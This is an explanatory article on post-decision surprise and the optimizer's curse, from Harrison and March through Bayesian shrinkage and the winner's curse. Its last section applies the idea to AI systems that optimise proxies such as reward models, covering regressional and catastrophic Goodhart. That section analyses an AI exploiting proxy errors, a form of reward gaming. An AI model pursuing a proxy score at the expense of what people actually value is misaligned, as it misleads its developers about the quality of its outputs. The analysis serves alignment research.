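# Post-decision surprise: why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

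## What Harrison and March meant by post-decision surprise

Post-decision surprise is the difference between what a chosen option turns out to be worth and what the chooser had estimated. Someone who uses imperfect estimates to pick the best-looking of several options should expect a negative surprise, meaning that on average the option is worth less than estimated. This happens even when the forecasters are honest and their errors on each option average out to zero. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, so choosing the top-ranked option tends to select for both.

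Managers encounter the effect when they choose investment projects, and AI developers encounter it when they keep whichever version of a system scored best on a test. The effect means that the forecast for the chosen option is too high. It would take separate evidence to show that another option would have been better, or that searching through more candidates leaves the chooser with something worse.

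### The 1984 paper

J. Richard Harrison and James G. March set out the idea in *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*, 1984). March, of Stanford, was known for studying how organisations actually reach decisions. He and Harrison started from a standard account of intelligent choice, in which a decision maker estimates the future value of each alternative and picks the best. The procedure is reasonable, but anyone who follows it should expect repeated disappointments.

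In a review of research on how organisations learn, *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) cited the 1984 article for "a structural bias toward post-decision disappointment in ordinary decision-making". The bias is structural because it comes from estimating the value of each option and then choosing the one with the highest estimate. A more careful forecaster can reduce it by making smaller errors but can't eliminate it by being impartial.

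Parts of the idea were already in circulation, since Brown had made a similar point about capital budgeting in 1974. Most people now know the effect by the name that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave it. (Some library catalogues credit the 1984 article to J. Michael Harrison, who wrote on the mathematics of financial trading. The reference list of *The Optimizer's Curse* has the right initials, J. R.)

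### Definitions and a worked example

An option's true value, *t*, is what it is really worth to the chooser, and *x* is the chooser's estimate of that value before deciding. The estimate's error is *e* = *x* − *t*. An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero for that option before any selection. Post-decision surprise is *t* − *x* for the chosen option, so it is negative when the option disappoints. Expected disappointment is the average of *x* − *t* for the chosen option.

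Suppose every option is worth exactly 100, and every estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. With one option, the estimate averages 100. With two, the higher estimate is 110 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages ¾ × 110 + ¼ × 90 = 105. The average is 107.5 with three options, about 109.4 with five, and 110 − 20/2ⁿ with *n*. Expected disappointment rises from 0 towards 10, the largest possible error, because a long enough list almost always contains an estimate that is too high.

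The choice itself has cost nothing in this example. Every option was worth 100, so no choice could have been wrong. To see a real mistake, the options have to differ. Let option A be worth 112 and option B 100, with the same errors of plus or minus 10. Four cases are equally likely:

| Error in A | Error in B | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Choice | True value of choice | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
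| +10 | +10 | 122 | 110 | A | 112 | −10 |
| +10 | −10 | 122 | 90 | A | 112 | −10 |
| −10 | +10 | 102 | 110 | B | 100 | −10 |
| −10 | −10 | 102 | 90 | A | 112 | +10 |

The winning estimate averages 114, but the chosen option is worth 109 on average, so the expected disappointment is 5. The chooser picks the wrong option a quarter of the time. Choosing by the estimates is still better than tossing a coin between A and B, which would yield 106 on average.

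### Why the expected surprise is never positive

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) presents the general claim in its simplest form: there are *n* options with fixed true values, an unbiased estimate of each, and a chooser who wants the option with the highest true value but can see only the estimates. The option with the highest true value is *b*, for best, and the option with the highest estimate is *c*, for chosen.

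1. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of *b*, because *b* is one of the options in the running. So the average of *x* for the chosen option is at least the average of *x* for *b*.
2. The estimate of *b* is unbiased, so its average is *b*'s true value. The expected highest estimate is therefore at least the highest true value.
3. No option is worth more than *b*. The highest true value is therefore at least the expected true value of whatever the chooser picks.
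4. Put together, E[*x* of *c*] ≥ *t* of *b* ≥ E[*t* of *c*], and expected disappointment cannot be negative.

The chain also splits the disappointment into two parts. In the example with A and B, the top estimate averages 114, the best true value is 112, and the true value of the chosen option averages 109. Two points of the disappointment come from the top estimate exceeding the best true value, and three come from sometimes choosing B. When all options are equally good, no choice is worse than another, so all of the disappointment comes from the inflated top estimate.

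The proof assumes that each estimate is unbiased whatever the true values are, and that the chooser takes the highest one. The errors need not be independent, equally large or bell-shaped. Expected disappointment is zero only when errors can never push another option above the best one. If A were worth 125, its lowest possible estimate would be 115 and B's highest would still be 110, so expected disappointment would be zero even though A's estimate remained noisy. An error that all the options share doesn't add to expected disappointment either. If one wrong assumption about interest rates raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and the shared error still averages zero for the winner.

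Between these extremes, the gap shrinks slowly as the options move apart. Smith and Winkler (2022), correcting a table in their earlier paper, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. Expected disappointment is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.78 when the spacing is 0.4, and still 0.63 when the spacing is 0.8, although the chance of picking the best option has by then risen from a third to about two thirds.

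### Optimism, regret and regression to the mean

Post-decision disappointment can occur even when forecasters are not optimistic and nobody is dishonest to get a project approved. Optimism, the explanation most people think of first, is a separate cause. An optimistic forecaster's errors average above zero on every option, including those nobody chooses. The two effects can add up. If the forecasters in the example added 5 to every estimate, the ranking of A and B would not change, but expected disappointment would rise from 5 to 10. An observer who saw only the chosen projects would find it hard to tell how much of the 10 came from each cause.

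Regret comes from comparing the chosen option with the rejected ones, whereas disappointment comes from comparing it with its own forecast. In the top row of the table, the chooser takes A, expects 122 and gets 112, which is disappointing but gives no cause for regret because B was worth only 100. In the third row, the chooser takes B and has cause for both, getting 10 less than expected and 12 less than A would have given. Regret can also occur without disappointment, when the chosen option matches its forecast but a rejected one would have done better.

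Disappointment can also mean a feeling, whereas the quantity *x* − *t* exists whether or not anyone feels anything about it. David Bell's 1985 paper *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* treats the feeling as a reaction to comparing the outcome of a lottery with one's prior expectations. A prize of $10,000 can therefore feel poor if it was the lowest on offer, and people may pay a premium to avoid that feeling.

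Post-decision surprise is most closely related to regression to the mean, the statistical fact that underlies it. Cases selected for an extreme noisy measurement tend to have less extreme true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats the *Sports Illustrated* cover jinx, in which athletes supposedly decline after appearing on the cover, as the same phenomenon, because athletes get onto the cover after exceptional spells, which are partly luck. Regression also works in the other direction, so the options with the lowest estimates are, on average, better than they look. Choosers rarely find this out because they do not take those options, so they mostly see the disappointments.

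### How people and organisations take the bad news

Decision makers may not experience a predictable letdown as a disappointment. Levitt and March observe that individuals often reinterpret their objectives or the outcome to see themselves as successful, even when the shortfall is large. Organisations can do the same if their leadership is stable and their parts are closely integrated.

Other organisations are less forgiving. Different groups judge the same outcome against different targets. People who opposed the decision feel no need to find merit in the result, and new leaders tend to describe their predecessors' results more negatively than the predecessors did. Politics before the decision also matters, because rival advocates exaggerate the merits of their proposals to get them approved. Levitt and March conclude that organisations are likely to judge outcomes more negatively than individuals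 do, or at least with more disagreement. The advocates' exaggeration is ordinary bias, which adds to the structural effect.

Harrison returned to the subject with Max Bazerman, a negotiation researcher, in a chapter on regression to the mean, "expectation inflation" and the winner's curse in organisations. The winner's curse means that auction winners tend to have overestimated the value of what they bought. *The Loser's Curse*, a study of how American football teams choose players in the draft, cites the chapter.

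### Rational managers who look timid

If the best-looking project usually disappoints, a manager who knows this should lower their estimate of it before deciding. In *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), the economist Eric Rasmusen concludes that such a manager would look overcautious to outsiders.

In his model, a boss runs a firm with a current policy whose value, *t*₀, is known from experience. A staffer studies a new policy and reports an unbiased estimate, *x*, of its value. Unlike the staffer, the boss also knows that the true values of new policies average *m*, with standard deviation τ. The average firm's current policy is better than a random new one because the firm picked it after some investigation, so *t*₀ is above *m*.

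When the estimate is high, the boss's best guess about the new policy lies somewhere between *m* and *x*. With normal distributions and errors of standard deviation σ, the guess keeps a share τ²/(τ²+σ²) of the distance from *m* to *x*. The boss should adopt the policy only if this guess is higher than *t*₀, and solving for the estimate gives a threshold of

*x*\* = *t*₀ + (σ²/τ²)(*t*₀ − *m*).

If the current policy is worth 100, new policies average 90, and both standard deviations are 15, the threshold for adopting a new policy is an estimate of 110. A new policy estimated at 108 has an expected value of only 99, so the boss is right to refuse it, though anyone who reads the staffer's report will think the boss gave up a gain of 8. If the estimates are much noisier, with σ = 40, the threshold rises to 171.

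Now suppose the estimate is 120. The policy's expected value is 105, so the boss adopts it, and on average it comes in 15 below the estimate. Rasmusen states the general result as a proposition that a rational decision maker will be disappointed on average after adopting a new policy. He credits the essence of this proposition to Brown and to Harrison and March. He adds that a disappointing decision is still correct if the new policy's expected value is higher than the old policy's, as it is here, at 105 against 100.

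This caution applies only when new policies are worse on average than the current one, which is worth 100. If they also average 100, the threshold is 100 and there is no bias. If they average 110, the formula no longer applies, because even a new policy picked at random beats the current one on average. The boss should then drop the current policy, adopt the one the staffer studied if its estimate is above 110, and otherwise take one that nobody has studied, which is worth 110 on average. The argument also assumes that the firm knows the value of its current policy. If that value were as uncertain as the new policy's, both would need the same discount. Rasmusen further assumes that the distributions are symmetrical and either single-peaked or flat, since with a lopsided distribution a particular high estimate can be too low. The proof with options *b* and *c* still holds for lopsided distributions,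 because it concerns the average over all choices, not any single estimate.

Rasmusen considers whether risk aversion alone could make a boss choose a certain 100 over an estimate of 110. It could, but only if the price of risk were about four times the one he derives from stock-market returns. This supports his own account, if the stock market is a fair measure of the price of risk.

Rasmusen's field evidence is more mixed. In a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman, 80% of responding financial officers at large American firms said that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high, and 59% agreed that decision makers adjust for this. But 37% attributed the overstatement to intent, which is a different mechanism. A World Bank review found that project appraisals predicted average returns of 17% in 1968 and 29% in 1980, while later estimates of the actual returns averaged 16%. The rise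 in predicted returns looks more like the result of pressure to lend than of unbiased noise. One company's records for 57 new products and processes hardly fit the pattern, since 26 forecasts were too optimistic and 25 too pessimistic. Rasmusen suggests that the unusual growth of the 1960s may have kept some of the forecasts from proving too optimistic. All of this evidence is compatible with the selection effect, but it doesn't separate that effect from ordinary optimism.

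A firm never learns what a rejected project would have earned, so nobody can prove the sceptical manager right. If an observer counts successful adoptions, the naive manager who believes every estimate will look better, because the sceptic rejects more good projects along with the bad ones. Rasmusen also offers an innocent explanation for what looks like throwing good money after bad. For example, a manager adopts a project that costs 100 dollars and is estimated to be worth 200, spends 20 dollars, and discovers that it is worth only 100. Finishing it costs another 80 dollars and brings in 100, a return of 25%. The manager is right to finish it, even though a new proposal with an estimated return of 25% would have failed the firm's hurdle of 50%, because the return on finishing is known, while the new proposal's would be a noisy estimate.

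Baron and Hershey (1988) call the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome basic to all decision analysts, and describe a long-standing worry that decision makers are punished for bad luck. Post-decision disappointment makes this worry worse, because an informed observer should have predicted the shortfall. Analysts can be blamed unfairly too. In the table with A and B, the errors average zero over all eight estimates but +5 over the four winning ones. A superior who checks only the adopted projects will wrongly conclude that honest analysts are too optimistic. A fair test would also include the forecasts for rejected options, but firms seldom see those options' true values.

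Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, treat each outcome in a manager's career as part capability and part luck. Organisations promote people with good records, who have, on average, had better luck than they should expect in future. Senior managers are therefore likely to expect better outcomes than they will get, and to overestimate their control over them. Levinthal and March also see some benefit in this overconfidence. Organisations tend to refine what already works and neglect new ventures, and some unearned confidence among senior managers may keep the new ventures going.

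## The optimizer's curse and its Bayesian remedy

Rasmusen's boss compares one new policy with a current policy whose value he knows. In 2006 Smith and Winkler analyzed the more common case, in which a chooser ranks several options and every estimate is noisy. Keith Brown had already pointed out in 1974 that if a firm considers many investment projects and funds only a few, the funded ones tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased over the full set. Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March. They added the name "optimizer's curse," measurements of the effect's size, and a general method for correcting the estimates. Rasmusen had already used the formula behind that method in 1992 to set his threshold for adopting a policy.

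Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A firm might pay consultants $50,000 for an estimate when the full calculation would cost millions. Usually nobody learns the true value, even after seeing the outcome, because the outcome also depends on luck. One bad result is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, and the curse is visible only in the average over many decisions.

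### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's basic example has three options, each worth exactly zero, and independent estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, expected disappointment is also 0.85, or 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. It grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly:

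| Equally good options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

Disappointment is also proportional to the size of the errors. A chooser who halves the errors can choose from 30 options and be no more disappointed than someone who chooses from four with errors of the original size.

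When the options differ in value, disappointment falls, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. The figures they printed in 2006 for true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation. A consultant, Tim Nieman, drew their attention to it, and Smith and Winkler issued a correction in February 2007:

| Step Δ between true values | Disappointment as printed | Disappointment as corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
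|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A careful reader could have caught the mistake. At Δ = 1 the chooser picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so wrong choices alone add at least 0.27 to expected disappointment, which is more than the printed total of 0.22. The printed figures wrongly suggest that the curse nearly disappears once the chooser is usually right. They still circulate in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which reproduces the original page without the correction.

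Both tables assume independent errors. In practice, options often share part of their error, for example when rival plans for developing one oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, expected disappointment for equally good options is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 0.85 to 0.60. Negative correlation increases expected disappointment. With two equally good options and errors of plus or minus 10, it rises from 5 to 10 if the errors are always opposite, because one estimate is then always 10 too high.

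### The winner's curse in auctions

The best-known relative of the optimizer's curse is the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. A tract is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company makes its own estimate of that value, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win.

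Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes two versions of the curse. In the harsher version, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder version, the winner may still make a profit, but the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated. Thaler likens the milder version to Harrison and March's post-decision surprise, and the arithmetic is the same. The textbook chapter *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* lists how far bidders should lower their estimates to allow for the curse, such as 0.85 standard deviations when there are three bidders.

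In an auction, many bidders each make one error about the same object, and the most optimistic bidder wins. The optimizer's curse involves one person making errors about many different objects. The bidder's problem is harder because having more rivals is a reason both to bid higher, in order to win, and to bid lower, since beating many rivals suggests a larger overestimate. Someone choosing alone only needs to correct the estimates, because there is nobody to outbid.

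In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) tested the winner's curse on 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class held four sealed-bid auctions for the cash value of a jar of coins or a lot of paper clips. Each prize was worth $8, which the students did not know. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 over the 48 auctions, so winners lost $2.01 on average.

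The auctions behind that average split almost evenly. In 22 of the 48, the typical winning bid was below $8, so the winner made money, while in 23 it was above $9. Bazerman and Samuelson note that a handful of grossly inflated bids strongly influenced the results. The students also bid no more cautiously against 26 bidders than against 4, although the winner is more likely to have overestimated the value when the group is larger.

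The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969, which found that 62% were dry and that the average lease lost $192,128 in present value. Another analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the firms profited, although 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more by bidding less. The companies were probably disappointed, but whether they lost money depends on those assumptions.

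### Deriving the correction

To correct an estimate, the chooser needs a prior for true values, with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the standard deviation σ of the errors. Suppose that both distributions are normal. Estimates vary partly because options really differ and partly because of error, so their variance is τ² + σ². Only the share τ²/(τ²+σ²) of that variance comes from real differences. That is why Rasmusen's boss keeps only this share of the distance from *m* to *x*. Written out, the best guess is

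E[*t* | *x*] = *m* + (τ²/(τ²+σ²)) (*x* − *m*).

An option's posterior mean is the average true value of all options that would have received the same estimate. Smith and Winkler advise ranking options by posterior mean and using the winner's posterior mean as the forecast of its value.

If the prior and the error model are right, the expected surprise is then zero. For any set of estimates, the chooser's rule picks one option, and the average true value of that option given those estimates is, by definition, its posterior mean. The forecast is therefore right on average for every set of estimates. This holds however the chooser uses the estimates to pick an option, so someone who chose by the raw estimates could also avoid disappointment on average by quoting the winner's posterior mean as the forecast.

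Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also does at least as well on average as choosing by the raw estimates, because that option has the highest expected true value given those estimates. Smith and Winkler did not spell out this separate advantage, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* does.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that choosing among unbiased estimates can't produce a pleasant surprise on average, because posterior means are biased relative to an option's true value. If *m* is 100 and both standard deviations are 15, an option truly worth 130 gets a posterior mean of 115 on average, and an option truly worth 70 gets 85. The method underrates outstanding options and overrates terrible ones, but these errors balance out over all the options that share an estimate, which is what matters to someone who sees only estimates.

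### When the correction changes the choice

Suppose that projects average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. A speculative project has an estimate of 120 with σ = 30, and an established one has an estimate of 112 with σ = 10.

| Project | Estimate | σ | Share of deviation kept | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 120 | 30 | 225/1125 = 0.20 | 104 |
| Established | 112 | 10 | 225/325 = 0.69 | 108.3 |

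This reverses the ranking. Someone who relies on the raw estimates will choose the speculative project, give up about 4 points of expected value, and should expect the result to fall 16 points short of the estimate. The speculative project would need an estimate above about 141 to be the best choice.

If both projects had errors with σ = 10, their posterior means would be 113.8 and 108.3, and the one with the higher estimate would still win. With a common prior and equal noise, every estimate shrinks toward *m* by the same proportion, so the order stays the same and only the forecast falls. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in July 2026 that the curse is that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimizer makes bad decisions. That is right when the noise is equal, but in the example with the speculative project, ranking by raw estimates also leads to the worse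 decision.

The post that prompted Gelman's comments simulates this problem for a charity evaluator. True effects, in lives saved per million dollars, average 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator compares 15 well-studied charities, whose errors have a standard deviation of 50, with 15 speculative ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200. In ten thousand runs, a speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice.

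The formula explains the result. The highest of 15 estimates is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. For the speculative charities, this gives a top estimate of about 389 lives, which shrinkage multiplies by one fifth, giving 78. The top estimate for the well-studied charities is only about 195, but shrinkage multiplies it by four fifths, giving 156. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities would therefore save about twice as many lives as one who always chose the speculative charity with the highest estimate. Ranking all 30 charities by posterior mean did slightly better still in the simulation, and picked a well-studied charity about nine times in ten.

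This assumes that the true effects of the two groups are equally spread out. If the speculative charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 400, shrinkage would keep four fifths of each of their estimates too, and the raw ranking would be correct. How heavily to mark an option down therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options of that kind, not on uncertainty alone.

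### Where the prior comes from

These examples assume a prior, but in practice the chooser has to find one, and mistakes in it carry over into the forecast. Take an estimate of 120 when *m* is 100 and both standard deviations are 15, so that the right forecast is 110. A chooser who believes that τ is 30 will forecast 116, which removes only 4 of the 10 points of disappointment. One who believes that τ is 7.5 will forecast 104 and be pleasantly surprised by 6 points. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats too wide a prior as the usual mistake, because people express ignorance by spreading their prior out. If so, some disappointment would usually remain after the correction.

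The choice of project may be less sensitive to the assumptions than the forecast is. The established project remains the better choice whenever τ is below about 33, which is more than twice the assumed value. But if projects average more than about 109 rather than the assumed 100, the speculative project becomes the better choice, because its less reliable estimate is pulled more strongly toward that higher average.

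With many comparable options, the estimates contain information about the prior. Their average is a guide to *m*, and their variance should be about τ² + σ². If a firm's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 and it knows that σ is 20, it can work out that τ is 15. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, in which *m* is uncertain too. The estimates then shrink towards a value between the chooser's initial guess about *m* and the average of the estimates.

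Online experiments suit this approach because a company may run many of them and can calculate the standard error of each. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives all the true effects a common prior mean but lets the prior variance differ between experiments. The method can then shrink the estimate of a truly exceptional effect less than it would with a single τ for all experiments.

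Gelman independently arrived at hierarchical models in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. The paper is about estimating the value of a plan that chooses between two options in each of many possible situations. Taking the higher estimate in each situation and averaging the results overstates the plan's value. Adding more situations doesn't help, because each choice between two equally good options has its own bias of 0.56 standard deviations. The paper offers two corrections, hierarchical Bayes and a parametric bootstrap, which estimates the bias using data simulated from a fitted model. Gelman now says Smith and Winkler's paper is better than his, and regrets that they did not work together.

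Correlated errors complicate the correction as well as the curse. Suppose three options come from a prior with *m* = 100 and τ = 15, and their estimates share a single error with σ = 15. The best option then always has the highest estimate, and its true value averages 112.7. A chooser who treats the errors as independent shrinks each estimate halfway to 100 and forecasts 106.3 on average, about 6 too low.

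### The objection that no precise prior is available

Ben-Haim sums up the difficulty with the Bayesian method by asking "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions). He suggests a rule that doesn't need a prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations without the true value falling below that minimum. If the minimum is 105, the speculative project's estimate could be too high by 15/30, or half, of its standard deviation and the established project's by 7/10, so the established project wins. With any minimum above 108, the speculative project wins. The chooser has to decide what value is acceptable instead of estimating what projects are usually worth. That may be easier, but the rule doesn't provide a forecast.

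Christian Smith, who had spent two and a half years as an analyst at the charity recommender GiveWell, makes a broader objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts the Bayesian method for organisations with long records of both estimates and measured results, but says that most philanthropists have no such records. In his view, calling for a Bayesian adjustment without a well-founded prior is a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be more troublesome than the problem. He imagines trying to estimate the probability that whole-brain emulations will be developed in his lifetime, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and settling on 1 in 1,000. A prior built from such numbers would look precise but be unreliable.

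The works Christian Smith criticizes include *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), in which Luke Muehlhauser calls the solution "rather straightforward", and an essay by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky says that estimates need a Bayesian adjustment but that it can rarely be calculated formally, so he relies on an intuitive prior. Smith finds this odd, since anyone who could describe a prior could do the calculation. He thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name.

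One reply is that the raw estimate isn't neutral either. The formula leaves *x* unchanged only when τ is enormous compared with σ, so anyone who uses the raw estimate as a forecast treats errors as negligible next to the real differences between options. This is hard to believe for a speculative cause, and even a rough discount would probably bring the forecast closer to the truth. GiveWell already applies a discount to treating parasitic worms, whose case rests largely on follow-ups to a single study, by multiplying the measured effect on income by 0.13. But the reply doesn't answer Christian Smith, who doesn't trust raw estimates. He recommends checking whether an option looks good under several different models, and funding work whose results come in soon enough to test the models.

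In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that he wanted people to keep putting numbers on things but to be much more sceptical of the conclusions. One commenter worried more about too little quantification than too much. Another cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that when some options are assessed much less reliably than others, the one that looks best can predictably be the wrong choice. This second commenter feared that the problem affects comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because the value of the research is far more uncertain.

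The lack of a prior matters most when comparing a well-studied option with a speculative one, because the choice itself may depend on the prior. When the options come from the same pool and their estimates are equally noisy, the chooser can take the highest estimate without knowing the prior, and needs the prior only to forecast the result.

A chooser who can get a second, independent estimate of the winning option can make an unbiased forecast without a prior. The first estimate is used to pick the winner, and the second serves as the forecast. Because the second estimate's errors are unrelated to the choice, they still average zero for the chosen option. The drawback is that the chooser uses only part of the available information to choose. The second estimate also doesn't correct a bad ranking. If the first round favoured a speculative project because its estimate was noisy, the chooser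 will have an unbiased forecast but still the wrong project.

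## From noisy estimates to AI proxies: regressional Goodhart

Harrison and March, like Smith and Winkler, wrote about estimates of the thing the chooser wanted. AI developers often have no such estimate, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. For example, the developers of a chatbot want good answers, but may train it to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. If *x* is the proxy score, *t* the true value and *e* the gap between them, then *x* = *t* + *e* as before, and the option with the highest score still tends to have a positive *e*. But besides noise, *e* can now include errors from things the developers forgot to reward or penalise, and these errors need not average out.

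### How the idea reached writers on AI

The 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* explains the optimizer's curse with an example of three equally good options. In September 2011 Luke Muehlhauser quoted the passage on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early writing on AI risk. In a note to his post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, he credits Harrison and March for the term "postdecision surprise".

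Muehlhauser asked whether Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell would be right to doubt an analysis that gave astronomical expected value to work on reducing AI risk, and answered that some scepticism was justified. Decisions made by AI systems themselves came up only in the comments, where one reader hoped that a superintelligence would be less prone to the problem than people are, and another expected it to be about as prone because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

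Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In what he called Goodhart's curse, an AI that powerfully optimises a proxy will tend to find cases where the proxy overstates how much people value the outcome.

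Yudkowsky and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who published a taxonomy of Goodhart effects in December 2017, both took the idea from the optimizer's curse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which formalised the taxonomy, cites neither Harrison and March nor Smith and Winkler. For the selection effect, it cites a 2014 blog post by Gregory Lewis, "Why the tails come apart". So Muehlhauser's note is the only direct citation of the 1984 paper along this route, unless the textbook also cites it.

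### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary cases, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for.
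- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal, like a teacher who changes grades without teaching anything.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the proxy for their own ends, as in the story, possibly untrue, of Indians who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

Post-decision surprise corresponds to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable because any inexact measure must diverge from the goal somewhere among the highest scores.

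### From disappointment to harm

An argument from the 1984 effect to AI risk would run like this:

1. The proxy is imperfect.
2. The AI searches a very large number of options.
3. Picking the highest score favours options whose error is large and positive.
4. Therefore the real result is bad.

The first three steps imply disappointment, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Suppose that true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, that the proxy's errors also have a standard deviation of 15, and that both are normal and independent of each other:

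| Options searched | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 132.6 | 116.3 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 153.2 | 126.6 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 168.8 | 134.4 | 34.4 |

Going from 10 options to 1,000 doubles the disappointment, and also yields an option worth 18 points more. By the shrinkage formula, half of every extra point of proxy score is real. Garrabrant himself called the regressional form by far the most benign of the four, and advised people who face nothing worse to go on choosing the highest proxy score. (That advice needs equally noisy scores. The speculative charities in the earlier example show what can happen otherwise.)

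A correlation between error and true value doesn't change this much, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the average true value of options whose score exceeds a high threshold. Measured from the mean, it grows in proportion to the threshold, with a factor of (τ² + *c*)/(τ² + σ² + 2*c*), where *c* is the covariance between true value and error. The numerator is the covariance between proxy and goal, so if that is positive, raising the threshold keeps raising the average true value. The correlation between score and true value among the selected options falls towards zero, so the proxy gets worse at ranking them even as they get better on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

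We can conclude that there will be harm only if we add another assumption about the errors. Researchers have mostly studied two: that very large errors are fairly common, and that the size of the error depends on the option.

### When large errors are common

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose an option scores 100 points above average. If true value and error are both normal with the same spread, each most likely contributes 50 points, because two moderate deviations are far more likely than a single extreme one. Now suppose both have a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|*v*|), where *v* is the deviation from average. An even split is then about 63 times less likely than a score that comes entirely from one source. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the extreme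 score almost always comes from the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under these conditions and with independent error, the average true value of the options above a proxy threshold falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises, because the selection picks out large errors instead of high true values. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options instead rises without limit.

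"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the chooser ends up with an average option. When the error is independent, a better option is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the options that clear it can't be worse on average than the full set. How bad an average option is depends on the setting. For a chatbot, it would mean answers no better than the model gave before anyone optimised it.

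Too much selection can still be worse than a moderate amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stronger, the average true value rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its starting level. By the paper's rough rule for such errors, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would not cause this problem. When true values have a heavier tail than the errors, strong selection works very well, because the options with extreme scores really are extreme.

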